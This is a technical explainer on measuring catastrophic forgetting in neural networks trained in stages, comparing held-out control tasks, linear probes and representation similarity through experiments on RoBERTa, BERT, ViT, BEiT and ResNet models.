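# Measuring forgetting across training stages with control tasks, linear probes and representation similarity

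## What does it mean for a model to forget between training stages?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of existing abilities as it trains on something new. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its weights. Training on new data moves the weights towards values that fit that data, and the basic procedure does not protect the values that the old abilities depended on. Researchers have known about the problem since the late 1980s, but it matters more now because developers build models in stages. A stage is one period of training on one dataset or objective. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so it can damage abilities the model learned earlier.

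Researchers look for forgetting in three main ways. They test the model on a task that resembles its original training data, train a simple classifier on its internal features, or compare its internal activations before and after a training stage. These methods can give opposite results for the same model, partly because "forgetting" refers to several different events.

### A model trained in stages

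In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) put the language model RoBERTa through two more stages of training. RoBERTa had already completed the first stage, pre-training, in which it learned to fill in words hidden at random in 160 gigabytes of general English text, including encyclopaedia articles, news, literary works and web pages. The team continued the same exercise on 2.68 million biomedical papers. The last stage was fine-tuning, which is further training, usually brief, on examples of one task. They used ChemProt, a set of 4,169 training examples, each labelled with one of 13 relations between a chemical and a protein.

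With the biomedical stage, the model scored 84.2 on ChemProt (in F1, a measure similar to accuracy), compared with 81.9 without it. But the model got worse at predicting general text. Its loss on hidden words fell from 1.32 to 0.99 in biomedical text and rose from 1.19 to 1.63 in general text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct word in general text dropped from about 30% to about 20%. A badly chosen middle stage can also do harm that survives fine-tuning. Training on Amazon reviews instead of biomedical papers gave a ChemProt score of 79.4, lower than with no middle stage.

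Current training pipelines are longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion that included long documents, so that the models could handle longer inputs. The models were then fine-tuned on example answers, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and trained with reinforcement learning. In early trials of the long-document stage, a mix with two-thirds long text lowered scores on a set of general benchmarks by 2.5 points. A mix with one-third long text, topped up with shorter material from the previous stage, lowered them by only 0.8, and the team adopted that proportion.

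To locate a loss like this, researchers divide the model into two parts. The backbone turns an input into features, a list of numbers that describes the input in a form useful for the task. The head, which is the last layer, turns those features into an answer. The two usually train together, so the division is partly a convenience, as Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) note in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. But the head, unlike the backbone, is tied to its task. A head that predicts hidden words can't choose among 13 chemical relations. Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, therefore keep the head through further pre-training and replace it with a randomly initialised one before each fine-tuning.

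A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point in training, and every measure of forgetting compares at least two checkpoints. In supervised pre-training, people provide the correct answers, such as labels for the objects in photographs, while in self-supervised pre-training the answers come from the data itself, as when RoBERTa learns to predict words hidden from a text.

### From addition sums to the accuracy table

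McCloskey and Cohen made the problem famous in 1989 with a small experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by trial 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually. The network's forgetting was called "catastrophic" because it was so fast and complete.

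With two tasks, a before-and-after comparison is enough. For longer sequences, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a table that is now standard. After every stage, the experimenter tests the model on every task in the sequence. The entry r(i,j) is the score on the held-out test data of task j after stage i. The invented example below has three tasks, each a choice between two answers, so guessing gives 50%.

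| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| After stage 2 | 84 | 88 | 50 |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

Each column is the history of one task. The usual measure, absolute forgetting, is the score on task j right after its own stage minus the score n stages later:

r(j,j) − r(j+n,j)

Task 1 has lost 90 − 60 = 30 points after two further stages, and task 2 has lost 88 − 80 = 8 points after one. A negative difference means later training improved the older task, which is backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average these differences over tasks and reverse the sign, which gives −19 here.

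The amount of forgetting measured depends on which earlier score is the starting point. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) prefer to subtract the current score from the best earlier score, whichever stage produced it. In their example, a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. The task has lost 0.2 since its own stage but 0.3 since its peak, because later stages also undid the improvement from the second stage. Test scores are noisy, and the highest of several tends to be a lucky one, so measuring from the peak can show a little forgetting where none took place. Hess and colleagues divide the loss by the stage's original gain and call the result relative forgetting.

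### Shuffled features

All these formulas use output accuracy, the score of the whole model as it stands. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that output accuracy can collapse even when the model has lost no information.

Suppose a backbone produces two features, and a head outputs "cat" when the first is larger and "bird" when the second is. Every photograph of a cat gives the features (3, 0) and every photograph of a bird gives (0, 3), so accuracy is 100%. Further training on another task then swaps the two features in the backbone but leaves the head unchanged. Cats now give (0, 3) and birds give (3, 0), so the head misclassifies every photograph. Accuracy on the old task is zero, even though the features still separate cats from birds as well as before.

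The same holds for any number of features. If z is the feature vector and W is the weight matrix of a linear head, the head's scores are Wz. A shuffle multiplies z by a permutation matrix P, so the old head computes WPz, which is generally wrong. A new head with weights WPᵀ computes WPᵀPz, which equals the original scores Wz because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Computing the new weights takes one matrix multiplication and leaves the backbone unchanged. A new head can undo any other invertible linear change to the features in the same way.

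No real training run shuffles its features this neatly, so the argument proves only that output accuracy can fall without any loss of information. Experiments are needed to determine how much of an actual fall happens this way. But the mechanism is realistic. In many continual-learning experiments, each task has its own head, which stops training when the task's stage ends, while the shared backbone keeps changing, so some mismatch between them is almost inevitable.

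Language models have a looser version of the same problem. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) manually examined the errors of models further pre-trained on code. In one example, a model asked who was president of the United States may respond and then continue into code, which often contains answers too, making the real one hard to extract for scoring. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Without them, some of these cases would have counted as lost knowledge.

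### Three separate questions

One number cannot distinguish these cases, so it pays to ask three things separately.

Output accuracy directly measures whether the model can still do the task. For anyone who intends to use the model as it is, a mismatched head is as much of a problem as a badly damaged backbone.

*Can the model recover the ability with little retraining?* This matters to someone who plans to fine-tune the model. The first studies counted a pattern as forgotten when the network's output strayed too far from the right one. French recounts that Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly. Later work found cases where relearning was not quick. A common modern test, the linear probe, freezes the backbone and trains a new linear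 head on its features. A claim that an ability is recoverable is only meaningful with a stated limit on data and computing time, since with enough of both one can teach a network anything again from scratch.

*Have the internal activations changed?* Activations are the values that a network's layers produce for a given input. To compare them, a researcher passes the same inputs through two checkpoints and computes a similarity score such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which requires no labels. A change in activations is called representational drift. As the example of the shuffled features shows, representations can drift without losing information.

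The answers can differ widely for a single network. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on one part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the rest. Output accuracy on the first part fell from about 85% to 64%. A new linear head on the final features scored 85.8% before the second stage and 80.1% after it. For the same layers in the same set-up, Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier measured a CKA of 0.22, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets of activations agree completely. So a new head could restore most of the roughly 21 points of lost accuracy, even though the last layers had changed greatly.

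Damage in a model's head is not always easy to repair. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced forgetting mainly to the output embeddings of words that were rare in the new data, by freezing parts of language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters during further training. Output embeddings are the rows of the last layer, one for each token, so they are in effect the model's head. Editing the altered rows after training recovered under 5% of what the models had lost, though other repairs might do better.

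### Why general ability is harder to track

Experimenters can measure how much a model has forgotten of an old task by rerunning that task's test set after any training stage. General ability from pre-training has no such test set, though it is often what developers most want to keep. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, identifies the loss of this ability as the main risk of further pre-training.

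Researchers often can't get the original training data, which makes forgetting harder to measure. Gururangan and colleagues had to estimate RoBERTa's loss on general text using sources similar to its training corpus, because its developers had not released the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues make the same complaint about reinforcement learning research, where the leading open work builds on models whose developers release the weights but not the pre-training data. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its developers publicly released the data and checkpoints from every stage.

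Even access to the pre-training data would not be enough to establish what a model has forgotten, because pre-training covers no single task. Loss on a sample of that data measures how well the model predicts text, and a small rise could reflect a slight change of style or the disappearance of a whole subject. Benchmarks are more specific, but their averages can hide forgetting. If a model loses 15 correct answers out of 100 during a stage and gains 15 different ones, its average stays the same. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count losses and gains question by question. In the widely used pipelines they examined, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with heavier losses in some areas, such as questions about culture.

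Forgetting involves more than facts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Thede and colleagues, who found that later training also changes how well models handle different languages, follow instructions and match their confidence to their accuracy. No test set covers all of these abilities, so anyone measuring general forgetting has to choose which ones will represent the rest. Cossu and colleagues make this choice explicit. They assume the original dataset is no longer available and use a control task in its place. The task is held out from the later training stages and is more similar to the original data than to the data used in those stages.

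## How does a held-out control task measure forgetting when the pre-training data is gone?

An experimenter can measure forgetting by fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on a control task and comparing the test scores. If copies of later checkpoints do worse than a copy of the original model, training has destroyed something that used to help with the task. Cossu and colleagues developed a step-by-step procedure for this and applied it to language and image models. They concluded that self-supervised training largely prevents forgetting, but their experiments can't establish a conclusion that strong.

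### The procedure

The experimenter needs a pre-trained model, a sequence of new training stages and a control dataset.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the control task and record its test accuracy, A₀.
2. Split the data for the next stage into a part for pre-training and a labelled part for checking what the model learned.
3. Continue pre-training on the first part, starting from the weights that the previous stage produced.
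4. Fine-tune a copy of the resulting model on the labelled part and test it.
5. Fine-tune another copy on the control task and record its test accuracy, Aᵢ, where i is the number of the stage.
6. Compare the two control scores. The forgetting so far is A₀ − Aᵢ. Then go back to step 2 for the next stage.

The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the model on the control task and sets the copy aside after testing it, so the model that enters the next stage has never trained on that task. Fine-tuning the original model would add the control task to the training sequence, and the experiment would then measure how well the model retains the control task itself.

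Each fine-tuning run starts with a new random head and updates every weight in the copy. This prevents the score from dropping just because an old head no longer matches a changed backbone, as happened in the shuffled-features example. The method requires one extra fine-tuning run per stage for every control task.

The two conditions on the control data prevent different errors. If the later training stages included the control data, the model would in effect be trained for the test. Earlier studies of repeated pre-training mostly measured forgetting on tasks from the training sequence, so their results depended on which subjects the sequence included. If the control data resembled the new material more than the original, improvement in the new subject could hide forgetting. For example, if a developer trained a general language model on biomedical papers and used a chemistry exam as the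 control, the score might well rise even as the model's knowledge of everything else declined.

Step 4 guards against a model passing because it learned nothing new, as would happen with a learning rate close to zero. In the 2024 journal version of their study, Cossu and colleagues report that RoBERTa classified scientific abstracts with 80.35% accuracy before any new stage, 82.59% after one and 83.24% after five. The accuracy of BERT, a slightly older model also trained to predict hidden words, rose from 80.97% to 82.64% and then 83.08%.

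So the models did learn something, most of it in the first stage, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In an appendix to the journal version, Cossu and colleagues describe a variant in which they trained RoBERTa on all the abstracts in a single stage. Its classification score was 82.25 before that stage and 82.26 after it. The unmodified RoBERTa scored 80.35 in one set of runs and 82.25 in another, a difference almost as large as the improvement the check is supposed to detect. The gain is clearer when fine-tuning lasts only one epoch (one pass through the training examples). RoBERTa then rose from 79.27 to 81.01 in the single-stage variant and from 78.10 to 81.19 over the five stages.

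### Physics abstracts, tweets and questions

For the language experiment, the team trained the 12-layer versions of RoBERTa and BERT on abstracts from ten physics and astronomy categories on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Each of the five training stages used two categories, with 10,000 training abstracts per category. The models continued to predict hidden words, as in their original training. The categories were chosen to be similar (four are branches of condensed matter physics) so that a single word would not reveal an abstract's category in the classification test.

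One control task was to identify the emotion in a tweet. The other was QNLI, in which the model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. The team expected the physics abstracts to disrupt what the models knew that was relevant to these tasks, but they barely did.

| Accuracy after full fine-tuning | Before new stages | After stage 1 | After stage 5 | Points lost |
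|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tweets | 93.40 | 93.40 | 92.90 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.73 | 91.96 | 92.07 | 0.66 |
| BERT, tweets | 93.05 | 92.95 | 92.45 | 0.60 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.43 | 90.28 | 90.01 | 0.42 |

RoBERTa's score on QNLI dropped after the first stage, and the drop did not grow. Another version of RoBERTa, with new vocabulary entries for common scientific words, scored 94.10 on tweets after the five stages, higher than the original model. Changes of half a point in either direction probably mean little. With one epoch of fine-tuning, the drops were still small, and the largest was BERT's on QNLI, from 90.43 to 89.29. The drops were larger on some parts of SentEval, a third control made up of 20 small tests of what a model's sentence features contain.

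These stages were also small, since twenty thousand abstracts is very little text next to the 160 gigabytes in RoBERTa's original training. According to the paper, its findings need validation at larger scale. The result is good evidence that a small amount of training on specialised text does little harm to performance on these two tasks, but much weaker evidence about a stage of 100 billion tokens.

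For contrast, Cossu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa as in classic forgetting experiments. They trained it to classify the abstracts directly, two categories per stage, then tested it on all ten with no further fine-tuning. Accuracy was 19.95%, compared with 80.00% for a model that learned all ten at once. Two categories make up 20% of the test, so the model was getting only the last two right. Mixing 500 old abstracts into later stages raised accuracy to 52.94%.

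The experiments behind the 19.95 and the 92.90 differ in measurement as well as training, so the gap between the scores doesn't establish that pre-training on raw text preserves more of what a model has learned than training on labels does. The 19.95 is an output accuracy, and a head that has just been trained for a whole stage on two categories will tend to answer with those two whatever the backbone still contains. The 92.90 comes from a model that had a new head and a full round of fine-tuning. A proper comparison would require fine-tuning the collapsed classifier on the tweets and on QNLI too, and the paper doesn't report that result.

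### Household objects after five stages of wildlife

The image experiment produced real losses. It started with three networks that had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things and animals. ResNet101 is a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Both had learned from labels, while BEiT, which has the same design as ViT, had learned by predicting the content of hidden patches. All three then trained in five stages on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. Only ResNet101 and ViT used the species labels.

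The control task came from *CORe50* (Lomonaco and Maltoni, 2017), a set of short videos of 50 household objects such as cups, scissors and remote controls. A person holds each object in front of the camera in 11 settings, and the model has to identify which of the 50 objects is shown. The standard split reserves three settings for testing, so the model must recognise objects against backgrounds that aren't in the training set.

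| Model | New training | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | labels | 94.72 | 89.88 | 74.35 | 20.37 |
| ViT, 12 layers | labels | 90.56 | 90.29 | 77.42 | 13.14 |
| BEiT, 12 layers | hidden patches | 90.15 | 88.37 | 86.46 | 3.69 |
| ViT, 24 layers | labels | 92.95 | 91.50 | 87.72 | 5.23 |
| BEiT, 24 layers | hidden patches | 90.41 | 89.78 | 90.09 | 0.32 |

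The 12-layer ViT's control-task score barely fell in the first stage, then dropped nine points in the second. ResNet's score kept falling until the end. Testing after only one stage would have missed most of the loss in both models.

With one epoch of fine-tuning for each checkpoint, ResNet's score fell from 94.28 for the original to 57.60 for the later one. That is a loss of almost 37 points, compared with 20 after full fine-tuning. The original ResNet came within half a point of its best score in one epoch, while the later one needed many more epochs and still fell well short. The one-epoch loss was 14.8 points for ViT and 5.5 for the smaller BEiT. Both checkpoints need the same amount of fine-tuning. The original BEiT reached only 82.51 in one epoch, so comparing its fully tuned score of 90.15 with the later checkpoint's one-epoch score of 77.06 would more than double the apparent loss.

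The image experiment has no counterpart to step 4. To save computing time, Cossu and colleagues did not test how well each model had learned to recognise species, and relied instead on earlier studies and their own language results. BEiT's small loss could therefore mean either that its training preserved the old features while adding new ones, or that the network changed less and learned less about wildlife.

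### Does self-supervised training protect a model?

Cossu and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines how much a model forgets, and that architecture and depth matter little. All the self-supervised models forgot little, while ResNet101 and the 12-layer ViT, which were trained on labels, forgot more. BEiT and ViT are the best pair to compare because they share an architecture.

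Depth complicates this conclusion. Going from 12 to 24 layers cut ViT's loss by almost eight points, from 13.1 to 5.2, with the same objective. The two 24-layer models, which have different objectives, are only about five points apart. A deep model trained on labels came close to a shallower self-supervised one. The authors mention this exception in an appendix and add that the large ViT was unstable in fine-tuning, usually reaching its best accuracy after one epoch and then getting worse. This instability makes the 5.2 figure uncertain, but it doesn't rule out an effect of depth.

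The experiments also omit the cases that would settle the question. No ResNet was trained without labels, and the only language model trained on labels, the sequential classifier, was not given the control tests. BEiT and ViT differed in more than their use of labels. BEiT was trained to predict the codes that a separate network assigned to hidden image patches. That network was kept fixed, so the set of possible codes was the same in every stage. The language models' vocabulary was nearly constant too, whereas ResNet and ViT had to learn new species labels at each stage. Perhaps a stable set of answers protects the features, whether or not people supplied the answers.

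In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison, using a ResNet-18 and the same images for every method. The networks learned CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The researchers scored the features on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, by giving each test image the label of the training images whose features were nearest. After the second stage, this score had fallen by 12.4 points with ordinary training on labels and by 9.7 points with self-supervised training.

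Then they made one change to the supervised network, inserting a projector between the backbone and the head. A projector is a small stack of extra layers, common in self-supervised methods for images, which they threw away after training. With the projector, training on labels lost only 4.5 points, less than half as much as the self-supervised method. The projector also helped on longer sequences. On CIFAR-100 divided into five stages, it raised the final accuracy of supervised training from 45.3 to 61.9, compared with 54.1 for the best self-supervised method.

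A likely reason is that ordinary training on labels makes the features less varied. Marczak and colleagues found that most of the variation in a supervised network's features lay along roughly as many directions as there were classes, which leaves little that could serve another task. The projector seems to take over that specialisation and leave the backbone with more varied features. Davari and colleagues had already reported a compatible result in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Over long sequences, networks trained with a loss that uses labels to pull images of the same class together in feature space also forgot less than ordinary classifiers. Marczak and colleagues used a projector with that loss as well, and the results were far worse without the projector.

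The networks are small, the images are tiny, and the comparison isn't perfectly even because the self-supervised runs lasted 500 epochs per stage and the supervised ones 100. Still, these results make it hard to argue that labels themselves cause forgetting. The usual way of training with labels causes more forgetting than the usual way of training without them, and a developer choosing between off-the-shelf methods may need to know only that. But explaining the CORe50 results by saying "self-supervision protects" lumps together the objective, the depth of the network, the layers next to the loss and the stability of the answers.

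### How much could the score have fallen?

Full fine-tuning on the control task can restore what the model forgot during a training stage, because the task has its own training set, which is often large. CORe50's standard training portion has about 120,000 frames (though many are near-duplicates), so even one epoch is a substantial amount of retraining. If the model can learn everything the task needs from those examples, its score will recover however much earlier knowledge it lost.

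One way to check a control task is to fine-tune a network on it without any pre-training. The gap between the original model's accuracy, A₀, and this network's accuracy, S, is the task's headroom, which limits how much forgetting the task can reveal. If the original model scores 90 and a network with random starting weights reaches 88, losing everything learned in pre-training would lower the model's score by about two points.

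Cossu and colleagues ran such a baseline on their abstract-classification task, though not on their control tasks. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 80.48, less than two points below the 82.25 of the version pre-trained on general text. When the random network first trained on the unlabelled abstracts, it scored 82.50. The team used this task to check for new learning, not forgetting, so the small gap does not undermine their control scores. But it shows how easily one could pick a control task that can't detect forgetting.

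For QNLI, the baseline is available in another paper. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pre-trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia. They pre-trained a second version on the same text, with each sentence shuffled so that no word kept its original place. They then fine-tuned both versions, and a network with no pre-training, on normal sentences.

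| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled words | No pre-training | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 92.45 | 89.05 | 62.17 | 30.3 |
| SST-2 (is the film review positive?) | 93.75 | 90.41 | 82.0 | 11.8 |
| PAWS (do two similar sentences mean the same?) | 94.49 | 89.69 | 56.62 | 37.9 |

RoBERTa lost 0.66 points on QNLI over the five stages of physics, about 2% of what it could have lost if the random-weights score from Sinha and colleagues is taken as the floor. This percentage is much stronger evidence of retention than the 0.66 points alone, and it rules out any wholesale loss of the original training.

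The column for shuffled words is less reassuring. A model pre-trained only on sentences with shuffled words scored within 3.4 points of the normal one on QNLI. Either the task hardly requires word order or the model learned what it needed during fine-tuning. Either way, a stage that erased RoBERTa's knowledge of word order might lower the score on this control by only three or four points. Even on PAWS, whose designers swapped words to make order matter, the drop was under five points. So a small drop after full fine-tuning is compatible with a large loss of one kind of knowledge.

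No such baseline is available for the tweets. The most similar task in the table is SST-2, where a network without pre-training already reaches 82%, presumably because it can classify many sentences from words like "dreadful" without understanding the whole sentence. If the tweets are similar, RoBERTa's steady 93% on them is weaker evidence against forgetting than its steady 92% on QNLI.

Lomonaco and Maltoni's results show roughly how much pre-training helps on CORe50. Two networks of the time scored 37.82% and 38.09% when trained from random weights, and 65.98% and 69.08% when they started from ImageNet pre-training, a gain of about 30 points. That figure doesn't transfer directly to ResNet101 or ViT, which score far higher, but it suggests that CORe50 can show serious forgetting, as it did.

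Accounting for headroom can even reverse a ranking. Marczak and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-100 alone. These networks make a better baseline than random weights because the later stage itself teaches features useful for the earlier task. The scores below are accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the points lost divided by the headroom.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 only | CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 only | Headroom | Share lost |
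|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 93.7 | 81.3 | 79.4 | 14.3 | 87% |
| Self-supervised | 88.8 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 8.0 | 121% |
| Labels with projector | 93.3 | 88.8 | 84.5 | 8.8 | 51% |

The self-supervised network lost fewer points than the ordinary supervised one, partly because the first stage had given it a smaller advantage. But it lost all of that advantage, and ended slightly worse than if it had never trained on CIFAR-10. Running this baseline for a large pre-trained model means training a network on the later stages alone, which is practical when those stages are short. When they aren't, fine-tuning a randomly initialised network on the control task takes much less compute than pre-training one, and gives at least a first idea of how much the pre-trained model had to lose.

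Experimenters can also limit the rebuilding directly by fine-tuning on less data. They can compare scores after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 control examples to see whether the later checkpoint needs more examples to reach the same level. ResNet's one-epoch score on CORe50 is one such measurement, and it revealed 16 points of damage that full fine-tuning had repaired.

### Choosing control data

Control data should be closer to the original training data than to the new stages, but Cossu and colleagues applied this condition by judgement and report no measurement of similarity. They argue that physics abstracts have nothing to do with sentiment or general facts. Their judgement is easy to accept for QNLI, because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which both language models had trained on. It is harder to accept for tweets, which resemble neither an encyclopaedia nor a physics abstract. CORe50's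 cups and scissors look more like parts of ImageNet than like anything in iNaturalist, but ImageNet also has many animals, and we can't tell from a control made of household objects whether the models still recognised those.

One could easily make a rough check of whether the control text is closer to general text or to the new domain by training a small language model on a sample of each and seeing which predicts the control text better. This would at least catch a control that is too close to the new domain. It would not show whether the control covers the abilities that matter, and using several different controls seems to be the only way to address that.

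Work on current language models has mostly moved to public benchmarks, which the model answers directly with no fine-tuning. This avoids the problem of rebuilding, but the score then depends on whether the model still answers in the expected form. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to check models that had been trained further on new facts. LLaMA3-8B went from 65.04 to 64.69 and Mistral-7B from 62.34 to 60.68. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives about 25, so both scores could have fallen by roughly 40 points. The same study also ran a test closer to the new material, in which the models still judged the old versions of the updated facts to be true more than 97% of the time. A model that answers "true" to everything would score 100% on this test, so a control like this needs false statements mixed in.

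*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tests models adapted to medicine, using German versions of five general benchmarks as controls. These cover academic subjects, school science, arithmetic and the completion of everyday stories. It found no catastrophic forgetting and several small improvements. If the new training text is also in German, however, the model may get better at reading German, which could hide a loss of knowledge. Asking the same questions in English would help to separate the two effects. Harmon and colleagues rely less on any single benchmark by using 12, with nearly a hundred subdomains.

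Averages over such collections can hide a decline in one ability. *Replay on Demand* (2026) therefore sorts its control tasks into four groups of capabilities and computes forgetting for each group, so that an improvement in one cannot cancel a decline in another. It also measures the loss on general text that the model never trained on. This text covers everything a little, which complements the tasks' closer coverage of a few abilities. The control text was not among the selected general examples that the study's method mixes back into training, so a model could not do well on it merely by remembering passages it had just trained on.

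When a new stage is meant to bring a model up to date, the test questions can be divided by date, as in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026). Questions about events before the end of the original training data serve as the control, and those about later events test whether the model learned anything new. One set of questions thus covers steps 4 and 5 in the procedure of Cossu and colleagues, and both groups have the same format and similar subject matter. Like Harmon and colleagues, the study counts losses and gains question by question. The control covers only factual knowledge, so it would not detect a decline in arithmetic or in following instructions.

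Researchers don't need a stand-in for the original training data if they create that data themselves. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) pre-trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then introduced entirely new people in later stages. Because the experimenters know every fact the model was taught and that no later stage repeats it, they can test the original knowledge directly, without judging how closely a stand-in resembles it. They can also separate the facts from the skill of answering questions about them, by first teaching the model the question format on people it already knows. This makes the measurement exact, but it can't measure the loss of general ability, because a model trained only on biographies has none.

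## What does a linear probe on frozen features add?

Fine-tuning can repair damage before anyone measures it. A linear probe prevents most of this repair because the backbone stays frozen, so a good score depends on what its features already contain. Cossu and colleagues found far larger losses with probes than with fine-tuning on their control tasks, while Davari and colleagues found much smaller losses with probes than in output accuracy. These findings are compatible because the two studies compare probes with different measures.

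### The procedure

The experimenter needs labelled training and test data for one task, which can be an earlier task or a control task.

1. Take a checkpoint and freeze its backbone.
2. Pass the training examples through the backbone and store the features.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the stored features and their labels.
4. Pass the test examples through the same backbone and record the classifier's accuracy. This is the probe accuracy.
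5. Repeat at every checkpoint, each time with a newly initialised classifier.

*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses this procedure, which takes little compute because the large network processes each example only once. Freezing has to include the running averages of activations that some networks keep, since these can change even when the weights don't.

The classifier is a matrix W with one row per class and one column per feature. It multiplies the feature vector z to give one score per class, Wz, and training adjusts W so that the correct class tends to score highest. For a ResNet101 on the 50 objects of CORe50, W has about 100,000 entries, while the backbone has over 40 million weights, so the classifier can't rebuild much of what the backbone has lost.

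Representation forgetting is the fall in probe accuracy on a task between an earlier checkpoint a and a later checkpoint b:

accuracy(Wₐfₐ(X), Y) − accuracy(W_b f_b(X), Y)

Here fₐ and f_b are the two backbones, and X and Y are the task's test inputs and labels. Wₐ and W_b are classifiers trained on the task's training data, Wₐ on features from fₐ and W_b on features from f_b. If probe accuracy on a task falls from 80% to 72%, representation forgetting is 8 percentage points.

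Refitting W allows for harmless changes like the shuffled features described earlier. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) gives a more general condition. Suppose wᵀz′ is above a threshold c for one class and below it for another, where z′ are the old features and w is a direction. If some matrix A turns the new features z back into the old ones, z′ = Az, then wᵀz′ = wᵀAz = (Aᵀw)ᵀz, so the direction Aᵀw separates the same classes in the new features. A doesn't have to be invertible, so the new features can also contain extra information about later tasks.

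In practice, a probe may recover only part of the performance on old tasks. Gu and colleagues found that when a network trains with no protection against forgetting, its features come to vary very little along the directions that mattered for old tasks. A classifier could compensate with very large weights, but short training and penalties on large weights both tend to keep the weights small. The probe's training settings therefore affect its score, so they should be the same at every checkpoint.

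### Damage that fine-tuning repaired

Cossu and colleagues probed the image models that they had also fine-tuned on CORe50. The last column repeats the losses after full fine-tuning, for comparison.

| Model | Probe before | After stage 1 | After stage 5 | Points lost, probe | Points lost, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 82.50 | 61.99 | 22.01 | 60.49 | 20.37 |
| ViT, 12 layers | 91.90 | 79.38 | 48.25 | 43.65 | 13.14 |
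| BEiT, 12 layers | 52.75 | 52.34 | 52.51 | 0.24 | 3.69 |
| ViT, 24 layers | 82.39 | 85.62 | 68.27 | 14.12 | 5.23 |
| BEiT, 24 layers | 52.04 | 56.67 | 56.76 | −4.72 | 0.32 |

ResNet101 and both ViTs lost about three times as many points with the probe as with fine-tuning. The 12-layer ViT is the clearest example of fine-tuning hiding forgetting. After the first stage of wildlife photographs, its probe accuracy had dropped by 12.5 points, but its fine-tuned score had barely moved because fine-tuning on CORe50's large training set had repaired nearly all of the damage. The probe results are also further evidence that depth matters for models trained on labels, since the 24-layer ViT lost only a third as much as the 12-layer one.

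BEiT's steady probe score is harder to interpret. The original 12-layer model reached 90.15% with fine-tuning but only 52.75% with a probe, so its features contain much information that helps in recognising objects but that a linear classifier can't use. This is unsurprising, because BEiT's training never required it to sort whole images into classes. A probe can't detect the loss of information it couldn't use before, and for both BEiT models fine-tuning showed a larger loss than the probe did. The probe results are good evidence that the linearly readable part of BEiT's features survived, but weak evidence about the rest.

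The original 12-layer ViT is also odd in that it scored higher with a probe (91.90) than with fine-tuning (90.56). According to the journal version of the study, a probe necessarily scores lower because it trains so few parameters. That is true of the best possible fit to the training data, since fine-tuning could leave the backbone unchanged, but it isn't necessarily true of test accuracy, because changing good features can make them worse. The fine-tuned score therefore understates how useful the original features were, and the loss of 13.14 points is probably a little too low. The last checkpoint's fine-tuned score is 14.5 points below the original model's probe score.

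### Smaller losses in the language models

The probes also showed larger losses than fine-tuning in RoBERTa and BERT, although neither model collapsed.

| Model and task | Probe before | After stage 1 | After stage 5 | Points lost, probe | Points lost, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tweets | 60.05 | 59.15 | 58.05 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| BERT, tweets | 59.85 | 60.15 | 56.70 | 3.15 | 0.60 |
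| RoBERTa, QNLI | 69.43 | 68.88 | 67.55 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| BERT, QNLI | 77.87 | 75.62 | 73.44 | 4.43 | 0.42 |

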